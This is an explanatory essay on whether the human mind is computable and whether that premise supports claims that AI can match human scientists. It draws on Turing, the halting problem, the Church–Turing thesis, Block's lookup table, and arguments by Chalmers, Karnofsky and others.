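# Is the human mind computable, and does that decide whether AI can match human scientists?

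## What does it mean to say the mind contains nothing non-computational?

The human mind is computable if a computer program, given enough time and memory, could reproduce what it does. Whether this is possible is a question in logic and the philosophy of mind. Many arguments that machines can match human scientists assume the computability premise, the premise that some computer program can reproduce whatever in a human mind contributes to intellectual performance, as accurately as the performance requires. Here, that performance is scientific skill, meaning the ability to choose questions, form hypotheses, prove or test them, and judge the results as well as expert human researchers do.

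Defenders of the premise often say that the mind contains nothing non-computational. The term "non-computational" has had an exact meaning in logic since the 1930s, though in everyday speech it suggests something intuitive or mysterious. The premise is hard to assess without the logical meaning.

### Procedures and Turing machines

An algorithm is an explicit step-by-step procedure for answering a question, like the school methods for multiplication and long division. Following one takes no ingenuity. Mathematicians used this informal notion until some of them wanted to prove that no algorithm exists for a certain problem. Such a proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs a precise definition of "algorithm".

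Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) gave what became the standard definition of computation. It describes an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head that scans one square at a time. It is always in one of finitely many states. A fixed table of rules specifies, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what to write on the square, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next.

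*Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a small machine that adds two numbers. A row of marks represents each number, with one extra mark so that zero is visible. Four marks represent 3, and five represent 4. A single blank separates the two rows, and the head starts on the leftmost mark.

| State | If the square is blank | If the square holds a mark |
|---|---|---|
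| 1 | (never arises) | erase it, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | write a mark, move right, go to state 3 | leave it, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | leave it, move right, go to state 4 | leave it, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (never arises) | erase it, move right, stop |

The machine erases the first mark, moves along the row, fills the gap, moves back and erases one more mark. The eight remaining marks stand for 7. The machine can add any two numbers with six rules.

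Turing also proved that a single universal machine can simulate all the others. Its tape holds a coded copy of some machine's rule table, followed by that machine's input, and the universal machine carries out the rules. An ordinary computer does the same until its memory runs out. Turing's idealised machine has an endless tape, and a computation may take any finite amount of time.

A function assigns an output to each input, and it is computable if some Turing machine produces the correct output for every input. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a fixed mechanical procedure.

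### A problem that no program solves

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that has not stopped after a year may still stop later. For example, a program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program halts if and only if the conjecture is false. A general test for halting would therefore settle the conjecture.

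No such test exists. The usual proof is short, and the version here follows Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*

1. Suppose some program, call it T, always answers correctly whether a given program halts on a given input.
2. Programs are strings of symbols, so one program can serve as input to another, or to itself.
3. Use T to build a new program, Q. Given any program P as input, Q asks T whether P halts when it receives its own text as input. If T answers yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If T answers no, Q stops at once.
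4. Now run Q on its own text. If Q halts on Q, then T answered no, so T was wrong. If Q runs for ever, T answered yes, and T was wrong again.

However T is written, it fails on at least one input, so no program solves the halting problem. Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in it. Turing designed his machines to run for ever, and he proved that related tests are impossible, such as a test for whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The American logician Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

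A mind would be non-computational if it had an ability that covers an unlimited range of inputs and that no Turing machine can reproduce. For example, a mathematician would have such an ability if, given enough time and paper, they could correctly determine for every program whether it halts. Any process of this sort, real or imagined, is called hypercomputation.

A skill is non-computational only if no possible program could perform it, so a skill that nobody knows how to program may still be computable. Correctly answering a yes-or-no question about one difficult program is also computable, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer. Chance events in the brain are not enough to make the mind non-computational either. *The Computational Theory of Mind* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that computational models of the mind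 can include machines whose next state is a matter of probability.

### From calculation to thought

Turing's 1936 analysis concerned a person calculating by rule, which is a small part of thinking. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) traces the idea that the rest might be calculation too to Thomas Hobbes, who speculated in the seventeenth century that thinking breaks down into simple operations that a suitable mechanism could perform. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts gave this speculation a mathematical form. They hypothesized that networks of neurons carry out computations and that these computations make up mental activity. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam brought the idea into philosophy by proposing that a mental state, such as a belief or a pain, is whatever plays a certain role among inputs, outputs and other mental states. On this view the material hardly matters, so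 a Martian made of silicon could share a human's beliefs.

From 1975 on, Jerry Fodor proposed that the mind computes with a "language of thought", a finite stock of mental symbols that combine by rules. This explained why people can think an open-ended variety of thoughts, and why somebody who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor doubted that his theory covered everything. Scientists often reason from evidence to its best explanation, which requires judging which facts are relevant and which hypothesis is simpler. He suspected that rule-governed operations on the parts of a symbol cannot capture such judgements. His critics reply either that these operations can do more than he thought or that the judgements require less.

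The computational theory of mind is the family of views that grew from this work, and Colombo describes it as the main paradigm of cognitive science, though still a contentious one. One difficulty is saying what makes a physical thing a computer. *Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with the question of what distinguishes a calculator from a rock. John Searle argued in 1990 that a wall implements any program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's steps. If so, "the brain computes" would be true but trivial. The usual reply is that a system implements a program only if different input would have led it through correspondingly different steps, which is not true of Searle's wall.

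### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says "the mind is just a computer" may be asserting any of these:

1. Thinking is computation.
2. A computation can simulate thinking.
3. An affordable computation can simulate thinking.
4. A computation can be conscious.

The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is computation. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the theory distinguishes it from the practice of using computers to model the mind. Meteorologists, for example, simulate storms without supposing that a storm is a computation. The computability premise requires only that a computer could simulate the mind, so it could be true even if the computational theory of mind is false.

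A person could hold that the brain computes and still deny that a digital program can match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that some versions of the theory allow analog computation, which works on continuously varying quantities, and that philosophers still argue over whether every physical computation has a Turing-machine equivalent.

Turing's definition of computability sets no limit on time or memory, so some computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Computer scientists call a problem tractable when the time and memory needed to solve it grow slowly enough with its size to be practical. A proof that something is computable does not establish whether it is tractable.

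Consciousness is also a separate dispute. Some philosophers hold that no computing system could have experiences, because experience does not reduce to what a system does. They can still accept the computability premise in full, because it concerns only what contributes to performance.

An argument that AI can match scientists requires that simulating a mind be possible and practical. It does not require that thinking is computation or that programs can be conscious. Scientists produce information, such as proofs and hypotheses, and mathematicians can check and use a proof that comes from a simulated mathematician. A standard objection is that simulated thought would not be thought, just as a simulated storm produces no rain. The best-known related argument is Searle's Chinese room, which concludes that running a program never amounts to understanding. The objection needs to be answered in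 a defense of the computational theory of mind, but it has little force against a claim about capability.

### Why the bare claim is nearly empty

The computability premise is close to trivial when taken literally and applied to anything a person will actually do, even though it looks like a bold claim about the mind.

With an alphabet of 100 symbols, including a space for padding out shorter questions, there are 100<sup>1000</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible questions exactly 1,000 characters long, nearly all of them gibberish. A table could list every question with the answer that a certain physicist would give. The table would be enormous but finite, so a Turing machine could have all of it built into its rules, find the row that matches the question and copy out the answer. The physicist's question-answering is therefore computable.

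This argument holds whatever goes on in her head. Even if she consulted an immaterial soul, or an oracle that solves the halting problem, her answers would still fit in a finite table. The halting problem itself becomes computable when it is restricted to programs of at most 1,000 characters with no input, because a finite list of yeses and noes covers every case. Perhaps nobody knows how to fill in the list, but the definition of a computable function does not require anyone to know.

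Nobody will build the table, because the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. With one row written on every atom, the table would cover one question in 10<sup>1920</sup>.

Ned Block made a table of this kind famous in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), though he used it for a different purpose, to argue that behaviour alone does not settle whether something is intelligent. His imaginary machine holds conversations by typewriter. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each later remark, it picks from the conversations that match everything typed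 so far. The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers supplied all the wit in its replies.

Block did his own count of possible conversations, starting from an old estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He assumed, arbitrarily as he admitted, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and that an hour's conversation has room for 100, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> hour-long conversations. The size did not trouble him, since a point about the concept of intelligence needs only a logically possible machine. He thought the trick would also work for a robot, because sense organs distinguish only so finely, so a finite stretch of time allows only a finite number of distinguishable histories of sight and sound. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes the lesson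 he drew and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings, but this objection does not affect the count.

When the question is what AI can do, the problems with such a table are its size and who could fill it in. Only someone who could already solve the open questions in physics could write a table of a physicist's answers to them. A substantive claim about minds and programs must therefore say more than "some program gives the same outputs", and it can do so in two ways.

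One is to idealise the physicist and ask what she would answer to questions of any length, given unlimited time, memory and paper. The range of inputs is then infinite, so no finite table covers it, and whether a Turing machine can match her becomes a real question. Linguists and psychologists routinely idealise in this way when they say that a speaker can understand sentences of any length and attribute the actual limits to boredom, forgetting and death. Block conceded that people probably have an unbounded capacity in this sense and that his machine lacks it. But he cautioned that saying what a person would do with unlimited memory requires a theory of which parts of the mind are memory and which do the thinking, and that the two may not be separable. The idealised physicist belongs to a theory of the mind, and because the record of a real physicist's work is always finite, it cannot prove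 that no program can match her idealised counterpart, or that one can.

The other way is to ask for a compact program, one vastly shorter than the table it replaces. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to 1,000 digits would also have 10<sup>2000</sup> rows, and the adding machine above replaces it with six rules. But a compact program can still be unusable. That machine writes numbers as rows of marks, and a 1,000-digit number would take more marks than there are atoms in the universe. The school method of adding column by column and carrying is nearly as short and finishes in about a thousand steps.

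The halting problem shows that a short program can be extremely slow. We could work out which input-free programs of at most 1,000 characters halt if we knew how many of them do, a number of about 2,000 digits. A short program containing this number could run all the candidates side by side until that many had halted, then correctly report that the rest never will. But as the length limit rises, the running time eventually outgrows every computable function of that limit.

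Every human scientist is finite and has a finite career, so some program matches each of them, whatever minds are made of. A non-computational ingredient in the mind could prevent AI from matching a human scientist only if it made every such program too long to store, too slow to run or too hard to find.

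## How does the claim support the conclusion that AI can match scientists?

People who argue that AI can match scientists seldom appeal to giant tables of answers. They point to the brain, which already does science, and argue that a computer could do what the brain does. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Human brains produce scientific skill. (principle)
2. Nothing in the way they produce it is non-computational. (principle)
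3. A computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. (principle)
4. People can get enough computing power, and can find a program that does the job. (practice)
5. So AI can match human scientists. (practice)

Step 2 applies the computability premise to science, and step 3 is Turing's result about universal machines. Together with step 1, they show only that some possible program, on some possible computer, would have a scientist's skill. Any conclusion about what engineers can build depends on step 4, which short versions of the argument tend to leave out. This is easy to miss because "AI can match scientists" might mean either that such a program is possible or that somebody will be able to make one.

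A brain fits in a skull and replies within seconds, so it shows that a modest amount of matter can do science. The table of a physicist's answers could not show this, because it would not fit in the universe. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, calls the brain the only existence proof we know of that general intelligence is possible, in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. If the computability premise is true, some program can do science too, and that program is practical if the brain's work also takes little computing power to reproduce.

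### From the brain to a program

Turing (1950) gave an early and careful version of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He allowed only digital computers as the machine, and defended this restriction with his earlier result about universal machines. Given enough storage and speed, a digital computer can mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning one that jumps between finitely many distinct states. So if any such machine could play the game well, a suitably programmed computer could too.

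Turing saw that this argument does not cover brains. He accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, because a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He replied that the imitation need not be exact, and gave the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what figure the analyser would type for π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55 per cent chance of 3.14 and smaller chances for the rest. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

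The computability premise makes the same allowance, because it requires only as much accuracy as the performance needs. Turing's reply therefore works for science if scientific skill survives small disturbances in the brain. It probably does, since a physicist can still do physics even though her neurons never fire in exactly the same pattern twice.

Turing offered much less support for the claim that the whole mind is mechanical. He compared the mind to an onion. Each time we explain a mental operation mechanically, we strip it off as a mere skin, and perhaps we never reach a core. He did not claim that this argument was convincing, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

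Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers more support. His argument concerns emulation, a simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, at least approximately:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. The things that might prevent AI are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate efforts to stop it.

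He argues from biology that the brain is a machine. Every organ appears to consist of parts that behave and interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to make an exception of the brain. He thinks we will be able to emulate it partly because a computer can in principle simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can simulate any machine made of them. He also points out that science keeps improving our understanding of biological machines and our ability to simulate them. An emulation would be AI almost by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour in this argument, which sets aside objections such as Searle's.

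Chalmers's claim that the brain is a machine is weaker than the computability premise. A system could obey exact laws and still do something that no Turing machine can simulate, and the physicist Roger Penrose believes that the brain is such a system. The support for the computability premise comes from the claim about simulating microscopic processes, a form of what philosophers call the physical Church–Turing thesis. That claim is about physics, and Turing's analysis of calculation by rule does not establish it. It also gives no reason to expect emulation within centuries, since simulating a brain particle by particle would take an impractical amount of computation, so the timing rests on the general progress of science.

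If engineers can emulate any brain, they can emulate an expert scientist's, including her training and memories. That emulation could do a scientist's work, which an emulation of an average brain would not do.

Public statements of the argument are usually much shorter. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave one on 6 June 2025, when he received an honorary degree from the University of Toronto. In extracts from the university's video (Shimabukuro, 2025), he predicts that AI will do everything people can do. His one-sentence summary of the reason is that "the brain is a biological computer", so a digital computer should be able to do the same things.

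The Decoder reported that Sutskever relied on his own intuition rather than technical details in his graduation speech, and his argument has two gaps. First, a biological computer might work with continuous quantities, so the argument needs something like Turing's reply about the differential analyser to extend the conclusion to digital computers. Second, when Sutskever asks "why can't the digital computer do the same things", he is asking whether it is possible, but he predicts that it will happen. He also based that prediction on AI's continuing improvement, which is a different kind of evidence and does not depend on what brains are.

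Hassabis describes the brain as a "biological approximation to a Turing machine" and infers that it could, in theory, learn anything computable. That brains can do what Turing machines do is easy to accept, because a patient person with enough paper can follow any program's rules. The argument about AI needs the converse, that a Turing machine can do whatever a brain does. Hassabis says something close to this about mathematical intuition. He says that it "is not magic" but implicit knowledge that the brain acquires through experience, and that there is still a process behind it, which he thinks an AI system could in the limit model. He gives this as his opinion, and it amounts to asserting computability for the part of scientific thinking where people most often doubt it.

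### Why a possible program is not enough

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, recognised that universality was of limited use to them. In their lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976, they mention the common argument that a universal machine can perform any computation that is physically realisable, "provided that it is specified". Nobody had a specification of human intelligence, so they proposed a bolder hypothesis about what kind of system can be intelligent.

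A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols as physical patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy these expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which lets the system act on the object or respond to it. It can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out. General-purpose computers are physical symbol systems. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". General intelligence here means intelligence with the same scope as human intelligence.

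The hypothesis makes two claims, and Newell and Simon defined each of them:

- **Sufficiency:** any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised so as to show general intelligence.
- **Necessity:** any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, when analysed, to be a physical symbol system.

The conclusion about AI needs only sufficiency. Necessity is close to the computational theory of mind, which the conclusion can do without.

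Newell and Simon said they knew of no way to prove either claim by logic, so they looked for evidence. They supported sufficiency with the progress of computer programs, such as those that play chess. The first chess programs could do little more than play legally and with some sign of purpose. Later ones reached the level of human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years they were competing with serious amateurs. The evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and then wrote programs to reproduce the steps. Newell and Simon added that no rival theory of intelligence was specific enough to test in this way.

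In 1976 this was good evidence that symbol systems could handle many separate tasks, but much weaker evidence that one system could be organised to handle everything a person can. The hypothesis also becomes weaker if "symbol" covers any 0 or 1 in a computer's memory. *Physical symbol system*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau as saying that sufficiency is then "a given, unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic". Read this way, the hypothesis is roughly the computability premise again, and an engineer can't use it to work out how to organise the system.

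Chess shows that a computable method can be unusable in practice. A program that followed every line of play to its end would play perfectly and is not hard to write, but it would not finish in any practical amount of time. Newell and Simon observed that although a simple test identifies a winning position, no person or machine has a procedure that directly produces winning moves. Players have to generate possible moves and judge them by rough, fallible measures. They held that intelligence in a system with limited resources consists in choosing well what to try next.

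Even if the mind is computable, it therefore doesn't follow that AI can match scientists. Scientific skill could be like perfect chess, which a program could compute in principle but would take far too long to compute in practice.

A good but partial reply to this worry is that a machine only has to equal what scientists achieve, and they too are imperfect and have limited resources. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, although the game has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, by learning which moves were plausible and examining only those. Perfect science may be intractable, but that does not prevent a machine from matching human scientists if a brain can do their work in one lifetime. The remaining practical difficulties are that a digital computer might need far more resources than a brain to do the same work, and that nobody might find the right program.

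Turing thought that writing the program would be the main difficulty. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity in his day ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, and he guessed that 10<sup>9</sup> would be enough to play the imitation game, at least against a blind interrogator. Machine components already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But he could write only about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate about sixty people would need fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then teach it.

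Sixty years later, Chalmers also named software as the biggest bottleneck and wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Even after the success of large language models, Hassabis called it an open empirical question whether making them larger would be enough to match the full range of human thought. All three men accept that machines could in principle think as well as people do, but none of them thinks this settles whether anyone can find the program.

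### Reaching the conclusion without the premise

Some arguments for the same conclusion barely mention the brain. Karnofsky's 2021 post *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* introduced the term PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It means AI, either one system or many, that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

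Karnofsky bases his argument on machine learning. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, began by playing chess against itself with random moves. After each game, the training procedure slightly adjusted the strengths of the connections in its neural network, so that the network got better at predicting which side would win. Karnofsky imagines training a system in the same way at a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves would include downloading papers, taking notes and designing experiments, and human judges would score how much the system's work helped.

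Karnofsky calls this version wildly impractical and expects something more piecemeal. Developers might train separate systems to write papers, criticise designs or manage other systems. Systems might also first acquire general abilities, such as learning from textbooks, and then pick up a science much as a student does. Karnofsky concedes that this may take a lot of ingenuity, and he saves his argument that it is likely for later posts.

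He does not list the computability of the mind among his reasons. He calls a neural network a "digital brain", but this is only a nickname, and his argument doesn't depend on how closely the network resembles a real brain. He does need to assume that programs can do every indispensable part of research. A trained network is a program, so if some such part were beyond every program, no amount of training would enable a network to do it. But this assumption is about whether programs can produce the results science needs, so it could be true even if human minds produce the same results in a non-computational way.

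Turing suggested that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He noted that a person pretending to be a calculating machine would soon give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. More recently, DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of proteins without having to reproduce a structural biologist's mind. It learned from about 150,000 shapes that structural biologists had worked out over thirty or forty years, and could then predict a plausible shape for a new protein within seconds. In one year, DeepMind used it on all 200 million known proteins.

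Even an ability that no program can reproduce might not keep a mathematician ahead of AI. Suppose she could see, by some non-computable process, whether a statement follows from a certain set of axioms. Every statement that does follow has a finite proof, so a program that checks every possible proof in order of length will eventually find it. That program would be far too slow to use, but a more efficient search might be fast enough. Her ability would keep her ahead of machines on provable statements only if no practical search could find the proofs that mattered.

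Chalmers points out that his argument can also do without the premise, because it does not require an AI to be a computational system. If Penrose is right that brains use a non-computational quantum process, engineers could perhaps build a device that uses the same process. Artificial systems could then still match people, but this would not show that ordinary computers can.

So the premise is not necessary either. It mainly helps answer people who say that no program can do some part of scientific thought. If they are wrong, that barrier doesn't exist, but researchers still have to find a program. Emulating a brain on a digital computer might fail if they are right, but other methods might still succeed.

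### What a machine would have to match

Step 1 is too simple because scientific skill depends on more than brains. An experimental biologist also uses her hands, microscopes, stocks of cells, a library of earlier results and colleagues who notice her mistakes. AlphaFold depended on all of this indirectly, because it learned from protein structures that came from decades of painstaking laboratory work with expensive equipment such as electron microscopes.

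Turing had the players in his imitation game communicate by typed messages so that it would test intellectual abilities separately from physical ones. He did not want to penalise a machine for its appearance. He also proposed building a machine that could be taught like a child, and expected it to have no legs and possibly no eyes. He cited the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that teaching is possible as long as teacher and pupil have some way to communicate in both directions.

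For some sciences, the claim that the mind is computable is nearly enough to support the conclusion. A mathematician or theoretical physicist works mostly with words, symbols and data, so a program could take her place without needing a body. A bench scientist also has to handle delicate samples and notice when something looks or smells wrong. If the computability premise is true, a program could reproduce her brain's part in this, but it would still need sensors and robotic hands as good as her own senses and hands, or a human technician to carry out its instructions and report what happened. Written instructions may not be enough, because laboratories often rely on know-how that nobody has written down.

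To compare a machine with a scientist fairly, we should give both the same equipment. A particle physicist can't run her experiment without an accelerator, but that doesn't mean she lacks scientific skill. Replacing one scientist in a working laboratory, however, takes much less than automating all of research, which would also require machines to build the instruments and run the experiments. Karnofsky's definition of PASTA covers all the human activities needed to advance science and technology, yet most of the moves in his imagined game are reading, writing and design.

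Experiments also take time, and planning them faster doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. Hassabis hopes to avoid some of this delay with a simulated cell. Researchers could run experiments on it perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory, then use the laboratory to check the results. But the simulation would have to be built from measurements of real cells, and it would be least reliable where nobody had yet measured anything. A computer can work out what follows from known laws and data, but when these are missing, a person or machine has to make new observations.

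If a program can simulate each member of a research group, a larger program can simulate all of them and the messages between them, so scientific communities raise no new problem about computability. But a community also adds criticism, and a single emulated scientist would keep all the blind spots of the original. Karnofsky suggests training some systems to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and using their judgments to train the systems that write papers. This would work only as well as the judging systems do. If they shared a mistaken standard for which questions are worth asking, the writing systems would learn to meet it. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, and says that we do not fully understand how human experts do it.

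## Do the Church–Turing thesis and physics show that brains are computable?

Defenders of the computability premise often cite the Church–Turing thesis, reasoning that if a Turing machine can compute anything computable, it can surely compute whatever a brain does. The thesis is very well supported, but it concerns what people can compute by following written instructions, and brains may do other things.

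Logicians state the thesis in terms of "effective" methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an entry by the philosopher Jack Copeland, a method is effective if it meets four conditions:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each written with finitely many symbols.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error gets the result in a finite number of steps.
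3. A person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
4. It requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function whose values can be found by an effective method. Turing modelled his machine on the clerks, called "computers", who did calculations for businesses and governments.

The best evidence for the thesis is that Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined effective methods in very different ways, yet all their definitions describe the same set of functions. Nobody has found a counterexample. Turing did not think the thesis could be proved mathematically, and he described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". Some later logicians, including Saul Kripke, have argued that a proof is possible.

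The fourth condition matters most for science. Choosing a promising hypothesis takes insight and ingenuity, so the thesis leaves out the parts of scientific work that people most doubt a machine could do. The thesis covers a physicist doing long division, but it covers her decision about which odd result to pursue only if she is unknowingly following a fixed procedure, and the argument was supposed to show that she is.

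### The Church–Turing fallacy

Copeland coined the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the mistake of drawing conclusions about the mind from the thesis. In *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines it as supposing that the thesis, or some other idea of Church's or Turing's, entails that the mind has a computational explanation. A similar mistake that matters more for AI is supposing that the thesis entails that a computer could simulate a brain.

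John Searle, a famous critic of the computational theory of mind, made the second mistake in 1992. He asked whether a digital computer could simulate the brain and answered "demonstrably 'Yes'". He reasoned that, by "Church's thesis", a computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. But the thesis covers only steps that a clerk could carry out by rote, and a brain might take steps of another kind.

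Paul and Patricia Churchland went further and wrote that, by Turing's results, a standard computer with the right program can compute "any rule-governed input-output function". An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives the halting problem as a counterexample. The rule "1 if the program halts, 0 if it does not" gives every input a definite output, but no Turing machine can compute it.

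The fallacy is easy to commit. Piccinini wrote a journal article about it, *Computationalism, the Church–Turing thesis, and the Church–Turing fallacy* (2007). Yet in *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a post on The Brains Blog, he reports that he was astonished to find it in his own encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence. The printed entry claimed that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes".

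Allen Newell made a related mistake in 1980 when he took the agreement among definitions of computability as evidence about what every possible machine can do. Those definitions were all attempts to capture what a person can do by rote, so their agreement doesn't show what other machines might do.

The weaker claim that does follow is that a Turing machine can exactly simulate a device if computable functions completely describe its workings and its input is also computable. Copeland considered it an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need noncomputable functions. The answer depends on physics and biology.

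### Physical versions of the thesis

The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. A brain is a finite physical system, so if this thesis is true, the computability premise follows. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Copeland calls it the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis because the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently published versions of it in 1985, and Church and Turing never proposed it. Copeland describes its truth as an open question.

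Deutsch's principle was that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". He pointed out that a Turing machine cannot do this for Newtonian physics, in which positions and speeds vary continuously, because a Turing machine moves between separate states. He therefore described a universal quantum computer and claimed, without proof, that it could satisfy the principle. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject the principle for other reasons, to do with complex systems. The modern version requires simulation to any accuracy we choose, rather than perfect simulation.

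*Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions* (Pérez Castillo, 2026) explains exactly what "any accuracy" means. A number *y* is computable if a single procedure, given any whole number *n*, returns a fraction within 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of *y*. For *n* = 10, the fraction must be within about a thousandth of *y*, and for *n* = 20, within about a millionth. The number π is computable, but most numbers on a continuous line are not, because the line contains more numbers than there are programs.

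In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy tried to derive a physical version of the thesis from general facts about machines. He considered deterministic machines that move between separate states. He assumed that their parts have a minimum size and come in a limited number of types, that signals have a maximum speed, and that each change to a part depends only on its immediate surroundings. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything such a machine can.

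An imaginary machine shows why he needed such limits. It works like a Turing machine, except that the first step takes one second, the second half a second, the third a quarter, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a program halts, it writes 0 on an answer square, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two seconds the answer square is always correct. This would be hypercomputation, but by the 63rd step, each step would have to take less time than light needs to cross an atom.

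Brains obey some of Gandy's limits, since neurons have a minimum size and their signals have a top speed. But voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, or nearly so, and Gandy said his argument did not cover continuous systems. It also does not cover some exotic discrete systems. In general relativity, an observer near a huge rotating black hole might receive, within a finite time, the result of a computation that runs forever, but nothing similar happens in brains.

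Piccinini and Corey Maley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physical computation, separate a bold version of the physical thesis from a modest one. The bold version is that a Turing machine can compute any physical process. The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute any function that people could use a physical process to compute. Users must be able to choose the input, read the output and repeat the process, and a rule stated independently of the process must define the right answers. The system must also be buildable and reliable. They think the bold version is too easy to refute, but find the modest one plausible because every computing machine that anyone has built, or is building, conforms to it.

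The computability premise covers more than the modest version of the thesis and less than the bold version. A mathematician who could reliably answer every halting question would be a usable hypercomputer, so the modest version implies that no such mathematician can exist. But it doesn't cover much of scientific skill, because most scientific work is not a matter of computing a function fixed in advance, and a scientist who meets the same problem twice may do something different the second time. The bold version covers all of scientific skill, but it also covers black holes and radioactive atoms, which fall outside the premise.

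Direct evidence that a system does something no program can reproduce would be hard to get. Pérez Castillo assumes that a Turing machine can reproduce the reports of any reproducible laboratory procedure. An experiment that systematically produced results no Turing machine could reproduce would, he says, refute this assumption. But a program could reproduce any finite set of results by storing them in a table, so to conclude that no program can reproduce what an experiment or a brain does, we would also need a well-tested theory of how it works.

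### Quantum computers and chance

An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, so quantum computers can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Quantum computers work on qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit is one or the other. A set of *n* qubits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible readings, and physicists describe its state by a list of 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers, one for each reading. Every operation on the qubits changes this list by fixed rules of arithmetic. An ordinary computer can store the list to any desired accuracy, apply the same rules, and calculate the probability of each final reading.

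Even for 300 qubits, the list is impractically long, with about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, quantum computers can compute some functions much faster than any known ordinary method, but they cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. If brains were quantum computers, the computability premise would still be true, though simulating a brain on an ordinary computer might be intractable. Roger Penrose's proposal about the brain is different because it requires physics that no Turing machine can simulate.

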